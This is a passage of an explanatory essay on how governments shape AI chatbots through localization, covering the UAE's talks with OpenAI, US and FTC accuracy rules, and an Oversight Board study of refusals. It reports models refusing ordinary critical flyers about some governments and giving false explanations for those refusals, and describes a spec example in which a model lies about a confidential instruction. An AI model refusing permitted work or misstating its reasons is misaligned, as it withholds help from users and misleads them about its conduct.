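These questions ask for opinions, and a model can take a government's side on them without stating anything false. In an evaluation published in September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. This result calls for some caution because an agency of a rival government chose what to test.

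How much of the slant comes from the rules is unclear, because the Chinese text that developers train on also includes scripted news.

### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

The United Arab Emirates has its own AI developers but has also sought an adapted version of an American model. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, published by the news site Semafor on 6 February, that OpenAI was building the version with G42, an AI conglomerate. G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. OpenAI officials confirmed that the version was for the government's own use. It would be fluent in the local dialect of Arabic and might have content restrictions.

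One anonymous source who had worked on the project told Semafor that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed. On the day Semafor's report came out, OpenAI published principles for localization that rule out changing the balance of facts.

Other residents would keep the global version of ChatGPT, which would tell them when local law blocked an answer. Any political line would reach civil servants first. That would limit its audience, but civil servants write letters, school materials and decisions that affect everyone else.

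Neither OpenAI nor the Emirati government appears to have announced the chatbot's release or cancellation by early December 2026, but their cooperation has grown. On 2 November, Abu Dhabi's crown prince watched OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and local organisations sign four agreements. They cover the state oil company, the investment fund Mubadala, government services, and a five-year plan to spread OpenAI's models through government, business and education. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), the state news agency's account published by Gulf News, doesn't mention a specially tuned ChatGPT.

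The government agreement concerns rules rather than ideology. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi is converting some of its regulations into a form AI systems can read, so that the systems can help officials check permit applications. Officials can trace each assessment to the regulation behind it, and they make the final decision. A pilot already covers food imports. Hardly anyone opposes this kind of localization, because Abu Dhabi's import rules are facts specific to that place.

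According to *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), a senior official dates the partnership to early 2026, about when Semafor published its report. The chatbot may have become the permit project, or officials may be using it without any announcement.

The UAE also has influence over OpenAI that doesn't depend on its laws. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first pilot country for OpenAI for Countries. A G42-backed investment firm bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. Lee (2026) writes in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. No public evidence links this money to ChatGPT's answers, but a company may hesitate to offend a government that is both a customer and a source of capital.

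Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media. Models are unpredictable, users can trick them into ignoring restrictions, and open models are becoming small enough to run on a phone, where no company can filter their answers. Dissidents could also distribute their own models. These obstacles make it hard for a state to block every unwelcome answer, but they matter less if it only wants most people to hear its version most of the time, because most people use whatever chatbot their school, employer or phone provides.

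### Ten models and a protest flyer

With a local version, people at least know which country it was adapted for. The Oversight Board's study suggests that a government's limits on speech can also affect models that nobody adapted for it, even when the user is in another country.

The researchers tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. They sent every request in English from an address in Australia, mostly to computers in the United States. They chose five restrictive jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each, they named four targets, such as the president, the president's office, the ruling party and the government as a whole.

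There were seven requests about each target. Two were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were to justify or satirise violence. Each request was repeated five times, for a total of 14,000 attempts, and 13,524 produced an answer. A smaller language model sorted the answers into refusals and compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time on a test sample.

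On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 14% for the permissive ones. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
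| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek's two Chinese models refused about as often as Llama and Gemini 3 Pro, and much less often than Claude Sonnet 4. China's influence is easier to see in the opinions DeepSeek's models gave than in what they refused to write.

The researchers also estimated the effect with a statistical model that allows for some AI systems, jurisdictions and targets attracting more refusals than others. If *p* is the probability of a refusal, and *R* is 1 for a restrictive jurisdiction and 0 for a permissive one, a model of this kind has the form

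$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta R + u_{\text{model}} + u_{\text{jurisdiction}} + u_{\text{target}}$$

where the *u* terms absorb those other differences. The estimate of β was 2.16, which multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 8.6. For example, a model that refused 5% of requests about a typical permissive jurisdiction would refuse about 31% of those about a typical restrictive one. With only ten jurisdictions, the estimate is loose, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1.

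The legal setting made no significant difference to the other refusals. Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of jurisdictions, and declined the requests about violence 94% of the time for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. When they did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones, but also more likely to advise against protesting restrictive governments. Concern about risk helps explain the advice against protest. Of 232 responses that advised against protesting a restrictive government, 133 mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive governments. A few models that rarely refuse supplied most of these opinions, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

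The models' explanations for refusing were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4's stated reason for refusing to make a flyer about Turkey's president was that it didn't target political leaders "regardless of country", but it made all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro's explanation was that it could not produce content that violates Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting the monarchy. This doesn't prove that Google trained Gemini to obey Thai law, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause.

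### Do local limits really travel?

The Board can't tell why the models behaved this way. Companies may have trained them to avoid controversy, or the models may have learned from their training text that people seldom mock the Thai king in print. Several of the companies also tell users not to break local laws. Whatever the cause, the Board is concerned that a restriction Thailand imposes on people in Thailand ends up limiting someone in Australia. Its example is demonstrators in Brisbane who want flyers about events in China or Saudi Arabia.

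The experiment didn't quite test that example. The flyer request said there was a protest in the jurisdiction concerned, so a model could have assumed the user was in Bangkok, where insulting the king can bring a sentence of up to 15 years. Refusing might then be a clumsy attempt to protect the user. A better test would keep the protest in Brisbane and change only the government it was against. The limerick request didn't mention a protest, and models generally refused it less often than the flyer request.

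Taiwan is also awkward for the idea that models simply absorb restrictive laws. It protects political speech well, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 47.5% and 7.5%. No Taiwanese law explains this. The models may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because of Beijing's claim to it, or they may treat any disputed territory the same way. (The study's table of these figures seems to give six other models' results under the wrong names, since it has Gemini 3 Flash refusing a quarter of the Taiwan requests when that model refused none.)

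The study is small, with two requests for critical material and five jurisdictions on each side, and developers have since released newer models. It also tested models without the instructions and filters that companies add to their chatbots. It is good evidence that several leading models criticised some governments more readily than others, but weaker evidence that censorship laws caused the difference.

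If local limits do spread to other countries, that is a problem for a global model as well as for local ones. A company that trains one model for the whole world and wants to offend no government will be tempted to make it avoid everything that any government finds sensitive. A separate version for the UAE could keep Emirati limits in the UAE. Social media companies already do something similar when they block a post only in the country whose law forbids it. Whether this works for AI depends on where a company applies the restriction. A filter or an instruction can apply to one country, but if the company trains the restriction into its main model, it affects users everywhere the model is used.

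### The American standard of truth

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A truth-seeking model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Neutrality means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing its instructions to the model and its test results.

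Much of this resembles the factual floor that Kazeev and Phan propose, and it responds to a real failure. In 2024, Google's image generator drew America's founders and other historical figures as the wrong race. Someone who wanted one factual standard everywhere might welcome a rule against such errors.

The order goes further by listing ideas the administration objects to, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Some claims about these subjects are factual. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with typically white names about 50% more often than applicants with equivalent résumés and typically Black names. A truthful model should report that result when a user asks about it. But a cautious vendor may worry that an official will consider the answer ideological rather than truth-seeking, and may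 train the model to be vague.

The order applies only to government purchases, where even critics accept that the state has some freedom to choose. But its effects could spread to other users, because a company that finds a separate government model too expensive may train its only model to satisfy federal buyers.

A second order, in December 2025, instructed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026, it announced a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI, which would extend the principle from government purchases to the whole market. Its commissioners voted 2–0 to invite comments until 31 July. The FTC appears not to have adopted a final version by early December.

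The FTC presents this as ordinary consumer protection. AI companies advertise their systems as helpful and suitable for many tasks, so customers reasonably expect them to aim for accurate answers. A company that secretly steers its model towards an ideological goal is selling something different from what it advertised. Customers can't easily discover this, since a slanted answer looks much like an honest one. The argument applies to any ideology, so it would also cover an American company that secretly trained its model to flatter a foreign monarchy.

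The proposal also shows how a central standard can conflict with local law. The FTC argues that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which aims to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring, pushes companies to change their models' outputs for ideological reasons. It also argues that federal rules override such a law where the two conflict. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* explains that companies that alter outputs to comply with state laws could face federal enforcement. A company might therefore be unable to comply with both Colorado and federal rules.

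### Who can certify a model as accurate?

Three American digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that no original, undistorted model exists for developers to return to. Technically, a language model's accuracy after pre-training is how well it matches the patterns in its training text, not how well it matches the world. Post-training then adds developers' choices about which answers to reward, so no stage is purely factual.

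The groups accept that accuracy has a clear meaning in some cases. A system that looks for tumours in scans is right or wrong about each scan, and a single sentence from a chatbot can be right or wrong too. But the groups deny that accuracy makes sense as a description of a chatbot's behaviour as a whole, just as nobody can say whether a search engine's ranking is "accurate".

This is a strong objection to judging a whole model by its distance from some unaltered version, but a weaker one to checking what the model states. People also make choices at every stage of manufacturing a thermometer, and customers can still test whether it works. A regulator could show that a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a medicine without having to define a neutral model. The groups themselves accept that the FTC may pursue specific false statements tied to commercial harm.

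Their constitutional objection is more damaging. The First Amendment protects editorial choices, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the government may not "un-bias" private expression that it considers biased. The groups compare the proposal to an agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a permanent disclaimer whenever it thinks they put ideology ahead of accuracy. They add that the FTC's examples all involve the same slant. The proposal warns about developers who correct for "historical injustices" or pursue "equity", which gives the impression that officials have already decided which slant counts as a distortion.

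A future commission could use the same power against different answers. The groups give climate science, vaccine safety and American history as examples, and say they would object just as much. The main danger of an official standard of truth is that each new government can change what it means in practice without changing the wording, and every company under its jurisdiction has to adjust.

Fentonmiller, in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), objects that the proposal doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived customer. The FTC would have had a much better case if it had started with a company that promised accuracy and secretly delivered something else. It could then have punished the broken promise without ruling on how an accurate chatbot should discuss race.

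### When democracies restrict falsehoods

Some local speech laws serve purposes other than protecting a ruler. Germany can imprison people for up to five years for publicly denying the Holocaust, and France has banned denying it since 1990. Defenders of these laws argue that the evidence for the Holocaust is overwhelming, much of it from the perpetrators' own records, and that deniers mostly want to insult survivors and make Nazism respectable again. Germany's constitutional court held in 1994 that freedom of opinion doesn't protect demonstrably untrue factual claims.

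The defence is partly local, because a statement that is false everywhere can do more harm in Berlin than in Lima. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the free speech of a Turkish politician, Doğu Perinçek, by convicting him for calling the Armenian genocide an "international lie". The court distinguished this from Holocaust denial, which countries that experienced Nazi rule have particular reasons to ban.

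Obeying a law against Holocaust denial seldom conflicts with telling the truth. In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus. French prosecutors began investigating the claim, which was also false. The law restricts a model beyond what accuracy requires only when a user wants it to write denial, for example as dialogue for a novel.

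Turkey has used its law against insulting the nation to prosecute people who affirmed the Armenian genocide, including the journalist Hrant Dink. Germany's ban on Holocaust denial also limits what people may say about a mass killing, but a model can obey it and still give an accurate history. A model that follows Turkish prosecutors has to leave out or deny what most historians accept. Laws against insulting a king also conflict with accuracy, because they punish true criticism along with false.

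Critics of the bans think even a good one sets a bad precedent, because a country that accepts official rulings on history has to trust later governments to make them honestly. In 2018 Poland made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to blame the Polish nation for Nazi atrocities. It removed the criminal penalties a few months later. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2011 that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the right to free expression.

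These bans are still narrower than a general official standard of accuracy. A prosecutor has to bring a case about a particular denial of a particular event, and the accused can appeal. The FTC's proposal would cover a model's answers on any subject and judge them by what consumers expect, which is a vague standard.

### Which approach gives a government more?

Local versions give many governments some control, while an official standard of truth gives a great deal of control to the few governments that can enforce one. The UAE can shape the chatbot its civil servants use, but it can't decide what ChatGPT tells people in Canada. The US government might be able to, because several leading AI companies are American and sell the same models abroad. The Chinese government has less power over American models, but its rules affect the Chinese models that people in other countries download.

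Local versions do more damage where a government can also block the alternatives. It can then demand omissions and outright falsehoods, and residents have nothing to compare them with. Outsiders can still notice by asking the local and global versions the same question. An official standard that covers every model removes that comparison. If all American chatbots became vague about hiring discrimination within the same year, users might think the evidence itself was unclear.

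However, AI systems can tell every country the same facts without a government certifying them. The FTC's proposal is a reason to keep officials from certifying facts, and China's rules are a reason not to let local authorities decide what AI systems present as fact.

### Disclosure, rival models and courts

Disclosure is the easiest protection to provide. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* commits the company to marking each response from which it has removed something for legal reasons. The Oversight Board goes further, asking companies to publish government requests that affect a model at any stage, including training, and to tell users which jurisdiction and restriction led to a refusal. This broader disclosure matters because a notice attached to an answer works for a missing paragraph but not for a slant that runs through every sentence. The information also has to come from the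 company, since models give made-up reasons for their own refusals.

Disclosure can become a means of pressure if a government writes the warning. If a label states that the UAE asked for a change, others can confirm it, but whether a chatbot puts ideology ahead of accuracy is a matter of judgment. The digital-rights groups argue that forcing companies to display a label with that judgment would violate the First Amendment too.

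Rival models protect users when disclosure fails. A person whom Claude Sonnet 4 refused could have got the flyer from Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4 Fast, and researchers found the slant in DeepSeek's answers by comparing them with other models' answers. Developers can also modify open models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original censored. But rival models help only people who can use them. China keeps many foreign services out, and a civil servant has to use whatever the ministry supplies. Under an official standard, ten companies that obey the same regulator offer less variety than ten independent ones would, so foreign and open models become more important.

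Courts are the strongest check on an official standard where judges can rule against the government. An American court could strike down an FTC penalty, and Germany's constitutional court can review a conviction for Holocaust denial. Courts offer little protection against the political line of an absolute monarchy or a one-party state, where companies and users must rely mainly on disclosure and foreign models. Even independent judges can rule only on disputes that somebody brings to them. The three groups warn that a vague standard encourages officials to pressure companies informally, and if a company quietly retrains its model to avoid an investigation, there is no penalty for a court to overturn.

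## How could an AI adapt to a place without changing the facts?

A chatbot can write in Estonian, assume Estonian law applies and take its examples from Tallinn while giving the same account of events as it would anywhere else. A developer who wants this has to decide which parts of an answer may vary and check that nothing else changed. OpenAI has published unusually detailed rules about this, but they are stricter for ChatGPT than for the versions governments are likely to buy.

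### Which of OpenAI's rules apply where

OpenAI says it won't let anyone, including governments, use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or for "eroding participation in civic processes". These rules cover every use of the models, but none of them mentions accuracy.

OpenAI promises to keep the balance of facts fixed and to disclose legally required omissions, but only in products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. If a law makes OpenAI remove something, it has to state in the answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. OpenAI also promises to identify any information it adds, which would cover a paragraph a government wanted inserted.

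Companies that build products on OpenAI's models and organisations that buy ChatGPT for their members don't have to follow these consumer rules. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) only encourages them to, because the rules "may not make sense in all cases". It adds that people can always use the consumer version instead, but that is little help to someone whose employer or government blocks it.

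The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to schools and universities, so OpenAI's main example of localization seems to fall outside its stricter rules. A chatbot for a whole population is harder to classify. When OpenAI (2025) launched its programme for countries, it offered to provide "customized ChatGPT to citizens". The consumer rules should apply if OpenAI runs such a service itself, but a ministry that builds one on OpenAI's models counts as a developer and can choose whether to follow them. The version that OpenAI was reportedly building for Emirati officials is hard to classify for the same reason.

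### What a ministry could tell the model to do

In OpenAI's 2025 Spec, honesty is a default that an explicit instruction can override. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model argues against affirmative action as if that were its own view, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A ministry could write a similar instruction about a border dispute or an election. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, so the company could act against the ministry's account, but it doesn't expect the model to "police the truth".

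OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends this arrangement by arguing that a change in factual stance stays "transparent and legible" if it requires an explicit instruction. That is true when the user gives the instruction, but not when a ministry gives it and the user never sees it. OpenAI also commits never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions, but this commitment covers only its own products.

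Secret instructions create a further problem. Under the 2025 Spec, a model should refuse to discuss an explicitly confidential instruction where possible, but should lie as a last resort rather than reveal it. In OpenAI's example, a model has a confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". When a user insists on a yes or no answer about whether it has seen that instruction, it answers "NO". OpenAI expects this to happen only when somebody is trying to trick the model. But a citizen who asks whether a government chatbot has orders to avoid discussing a massacre is asking a similar question.

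The consumer rules have a smaller gap. The Spec tells models not to avoid a topic just because it is sensitive. In its Tiananmen Square example, a good answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre and mentions that China censors discussion of them. Refusing to answer violates the rule, and so does giving a pleasant history of the square that leaves out 1989. However, this rule is only a guideline, the weakest kind in the Spec, and OpenAI promises only that localization won't override stronger rules. Read literally, that promise means a localized ChatGPT could decline to discuss Tiananmen, although the stronger rule on honesty would still forbid the pleasant history.

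These rules describe what OpenAI intends, and the company says its models don't yet fully follow them. Training can lag behind a new rule or produce unexpected behaviour in situations it didn't cover. A national version therefore needs its own tests, even if its instructions comply with every rule.

### The newest rules, and other companies' rules

OpenAI published a new Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged. Users can still explicitly override defaults at the level honesty was assigned to in 2025. The gap for government versions therefore seems to remain.

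The new Spec gives local custom a more formal role. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it adds a default on following relevant social norms and guidance on using context to work out what people want. The norms for a condolence letter differ between Riyadh and Rotterdam, so a model that follows this default will write a different letter for each city. Honesty is a separate value in the Spec, which should stop a model from saying something false out of politeness. It is less clear what the model should do when politeness requires silence.

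OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A model that can judge which norms are relevant could adapt to places that nobody wrote rules for. But it would be harder to audit, because outsiders couldn't compare its behaviour with a list of rules.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for political questions because people often build the answer they expect into the question. For example, "Why does Pakistan occupy Indian land?" assumes that the land belongs to India.

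The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 lets businesses that build on Claude restrict its topics or give it a persona, but they may not make it give users false information that could deceive them. Claude should also tell users when it can't help with something, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. On paper, a ministry could therefore order Claude not to discuss a massacre but couldn't order it to deny that it happened. However, the constitution has no separate policy on national versions, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

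Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app are more general. They are meant to prevent factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, and they favour presenting several views on contested political subjects. An inaccurate account of a border would rarely cause that kind of harm, so these guidelines protect less against a slanted local version than OpenAI's consumer rules do.

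### When a law requires silence or a falsehood

Kazeev and Phan think developers can comply honestly with a law that requires an omission, but not with one that requires a false statement. Their example is the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people have search engines remove certain results about them. AI companies will comply with such a rule rather than leave the European market. Kazeev and Phan want them to interpret the law as narrowly as it allows and to tell the user when it has affected an answer.

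Some laws forbid telling the user that an answer has been restricted. In that case, Kazeev and Phan would have the company publish a list of the kinds of legal restriction it applies in each country. The list wouldn't identify the affected answers, but people in each country could use it to see which subjects to check elsewhere.

If a government wants a model to repeat a false account, the model can often avoid stating a falsehood by refusing to discuss the subject. This works only where the law permits silence. The Chinese standard described earlier, for example, limits how often a model may refuse questions on subjects such as China's political system. If a law requires the model to affirm a false claim, no honest answer complies with it, and the company must obey or leave the country. Kazeev and Phan note that companies have done both.

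Attributing a claim to its source may be another way to adapt without changing the facts. "The government's position is that nobody died" can be true even if people did die. A strict censor could forbid the attribution, but a less strict one might accept it, and readers would at least know who was making the claim.

A marked omission does less damage than a falsehood because readers know that something is missing and can look for it. If the omission is unmarked, much of this advantage disappears. For example, if a history of an election leaves out that the army arrested the opposition candidates, readers may conclude that the vote was fair even though every sentence they read is true. Under OpenAI's honesty rule, a model is lying if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change what the user believes.

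### Saying who holds which view

Models can also adapt to readers who disagree by explaining the disagreement to all of them. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend the three habits described earlier, which they call scoping, signalling and repair. They base these on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear.

Suppose a user in Delhi writes that Kashmir is Indian and asks for help with a school essay. Scoping means the model presents this as India's position rather than as common ground. Signalling means it mentions that Pakistan rejects the claim, since leaving out a known conflict makes an answer less clear. Repair applies if the user objects. If the user points out that Kashmir's ruler signed a document joining India in 1947, the model should add this relevant fact to its account. If the user only repeats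 the claim more angrily, the model should not change its answer.

Ordinary feedback training works against repair, because annoyed users tend to prefer replies in which the model gives in. Developers also can't test for repair by checking replies one at a time, because it depends on why the model's position changed between replies. Refusing to discuss Kashmir wouldn't count as repair, because the model would have left the conversation.

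Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason for a model to change its mind, and that this decision also reflects a point of view. The problem is greatest for questions of values. On a factual question such as who governs a town, almost anyone would agree that a current map of military checkpoints is a better reason than an insult.

Attribution can also go too far. "India says it governs Srinagar" makes an observable fact sound like an opinion. Arendt thought free societies lose unwelcome facts this way. A model should state settled facts directly and attribute only what people really dispute. It should also specify who holds a view, because "some people say" could refer to a government or to a few individuals.

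### Five ways to answer a question about Kashmir

"Which country does Kashmir belong to?" is hard to answer partly because "belong" can mean control or legal right. Control is easy to describe. India governs Jammu, Srinagar and Leh; Pakistan governs Muzaffarabad and Gilgit; and China governs Aksai Chin, a high, nearly empty plateau in the east.

India, Pakistan and China make conflicting legal claims about Kashmir. India considers all of the former princely state an integral part of its territory. Pakistan holds that the region's status is unresolved, that India occupies its part illegally, and that the people of Kashmir should decide their future in a vote, as UN resolutions proposed in the late 1940s. That vote never took place. China claims Aksai Chin as its own.

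The table compares five policies a developer could adopt. For the omission policy, suppose both countries require chatbots to leave out the other side's claims.

| Policy | What a user in Delhi reads | What a user in Lahore reads | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short global answer | Kashmir is disputed | The same | Who governs which part, and what each side claims |
| The user's official national answer | All of it is part of India | India illegally occupies part of it, and its people must vote on their future | That their own government's view is contested, and by whom |
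| Attributed claims plus who controls what | Who governs each part, and what India, Pakistan and China claim | The same | Who ought to have it |
| Omission with notice | India governs Srinagar and Leh, and the law required the removal of other claims | Pakistan governs Gilgit and Muzaffarabad, and the law required the removal of other claims | The missing claims, although they know that some exist |
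| Refusal | The chatbot can't discuss this | The same | Anything about Kashmir |

Pakistan's government calls Kashmir disputed and India's rejects the description, so the short global answer, "Kashmir is disputed", is less neutral than it looks. A company that chose it to avoid taking sides would annoy India's government far more than Pakistan's. "India and Pakistan both claim it" is safer, because it describes what the two governments do and either could confirm it.

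The official national answer is inadequate for people who have to act on it. An Indian hiker who reads that Gilgit is in India could plan a trip there and be stopped by Pakistani border guards. Adding "under Indian law" would make the sentence true, but the hiker would still need to know who guards the road.

Attributing each claim and stating who controls the territory gives both users the most information, and the answer can still be local. It can be in Hindi or Urdu, begin with the permits the user needs, and mention places the user is likely to know. However, such an answer is longer, and someone has to keep it up to date. It can also leave out the views of people who live in Kashmir if the developer attributes views only to governments. In a 2010 poll for the think tank Chatham House, 43% of people surveyed on the Indian side and 44% on the Pakistani side wanted independence for the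 whole of Kashmir, which neither government supports.

Where the law forbids a full answer, the next best choice is to leave out the forbidden part and say so. The user in Delhi then learns something true and knows that the law has limited the answer. A refusal conveys less, especially if the chatbot doesn't explain it, because the user can't tell whether the cause is the law, a technical fault or a nervous company. But a refusal is still better than a false answer, because it doesn't give the hiker a reason to set off.

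### What online maps already do

Map companies faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Janowicz and colleagues note that the borders on Google Maps depend on the viewer's location. People in India see a solid line around all the territory India claims, while people in most other countries see dashed lines that mark the borders as disputed. One reason is an Indian law that since 1961 has made it a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison, to publish a map of India that doesn't match the government's.

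Google also varies some place names by country. After the US government renamed the Gulf of Mexico in early 2025, Google Maps began showing "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico, and both names to everyone else. Changing the name does much less harm than changing the border. A solid line around Gilgit suggests that an Indian could drive there without crossing a front line, but neither name for the gulf gives anyone a false belief about where the water is.

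The precedent shows that a company can keep one country's restriction from spreading, since India's version of the border appears mainly to people in India. But a local version can easily go unnoticed. The map normally has no notice telling Indian viewers that people in Nepal see something else, so the kind of notice OpenAI promises would be an improvement.

A chatbot can explain in two sentences who controls what and who objects, while a map has to draw a line of some kind. But a chatbot's local version is harder for outsiders to inspect. Anyone can compare two screenshots of a map, whereas a chatbot may word its answer differently each time, so a researcher needs many answers from each country to find a consistent difference.

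### Matching local answers under a limit on falsehood

Developers could combine geo-alignment with Kazeev and Phan's accuracy constraint. As before, *L* is the spread of local answers to a question *q* in a place *g*, and *S* is the spread of the model's answers. Let *F(o)* be 1 if answer *o* contains a false statement and 0 if it doesn't. The developer then looks for the *S* that solves

$$\min_{S}\ D\big(L(\cdot \mid q,g),\,S(\cdot \mid q,g)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{o} S(o \mid q,g)\,F(o) \le \delta$$

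The sum is the probability that the model says something false, and δ is the highest probability the developer will accept, such as 1%. The limit can't be zero in practice, because a model could guarantee no mistakes only by refusing every question. The limit should be lower for the dose of a medicine than for the date of a festival.

The valley with the healing spring shows what the limit does. Suppose that 60% of residents would say the water cures diabetes, which is false. Another 30% would say that it doesn't, but that drinking it with one's family is a valued custom and does no harm alongside normal treatment. The last 10% would just say that it doesn't work. If the developer measures distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and sets δ at 1%, the best solution is:

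| Answer | Residents | Model |
|---|---|---|
| It cures diabetes | 60% | 1% |
| It doesn't, but the custom is valuable and harmless | 30% | 74.25% |
| It doesn't work | 10% | 24.75% |

The two true answers keep their local ratio of three to one, so the model sounds like someone from the valley who knows about the medical tests. This is roughly what supporters of the mixed position want.

But the model also gives false answers as often as the limit allows, because each one brings its answers closer to the residents'. A limit meant to allow for accidents then permits misleading one person in a hundred on purpose. To avoid this, Kazeev and Phan advise training for accuracy first and adapting the model only within the range of answers that pass. In the formula, the developer would remove the false answer from *L* and rescale the rest to 75% and 25%, so that the 1% covers only mistakes.

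The limit also has to apply to each question and place separately. If it applied only to the average, a model could get every question about a small country wrong and still stay under 1%, as long as those questions made up less than 1% of the total.

### What the developer would have to know

To use this design, the developer needs to know which place matters. A model can guess from the user's internet connection, language or earlier messages, but Kazeev and Phan think a clarifying question is best. The user's location may also be irrelevant. For example, someone in London who asks whether a contract is enforceable may be buying a flat in Lahore. Janowicz and colleagues say that collecting more context about users generally improves the fit but reduces their privacy, and that researchers don't yet understand this loss well.

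The developer also has to estimate the local answers. Janowicz and colleagues list several obstacles, including regions with vague boundaries, places with little data and questions that people rarely ask. They suggest adapting deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A geographic version would need written norms for many regions and periods. These would be harder to write than safety rules, because safety rules mostly sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse, while local norms come in degrees. Some would also be contested, since the Indian and Pakistani governments, for example, would both want to control the entry for Kashmir.

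Finally, the developer has to know which answers are false. They can easily check who governs Gilgit, but not a death toll that nobody has established. A sensible rule is to count an answer as false if it presents an open question as certain. "Between 300 and 3,000 people died, and nobody has counted" would pass, while either number on its own would fail.

Checking for false statements still misses misleading omissions. "India governs Srinagar" is true, but a reader in Delhi might conclude that India governs all of Kashmir. To catch such omissions, the developer would have to ask readers what they concluded, as with the encyclopedia entries on Taiwan.

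### Does a change of perspective change the facts?

The design assumes that a developer can change a model's perspective without disturbing its knowledge. Kazeev and Phan find some support for this in research by Han and colleagues, which suggests that a model's built-in values and the values it adopts on request work through different internal mechanisms. But that finding is about values, so it doesn't settle whether a new perspective affects the model's knowledge of facts.

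Tests of personas are less reassuring. In 2023, Shashank Gupta and colleagues told ChatGPT to answer as different kinds of people, such as a physically disabled person or a religious person, and gave it 24 sets of reasoning problems with known answers. They found bias with 80% of the personas, and on some sets the model's performance fell by more than 70%. Sometimes the model responded that a person like that couldn't do the mathematics. GPT-4 Turbo did better, but still showed bias with 42% of the personas.

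Mingqian Zheng and colleagues tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions, using 162 personas. Adding a persona didn't improve accuracy, and they found it hard to predict which personas would help or hurt on a given question. These models are now old. The tests of user profiles described earlier suggest that some newer models are much steadier than others.

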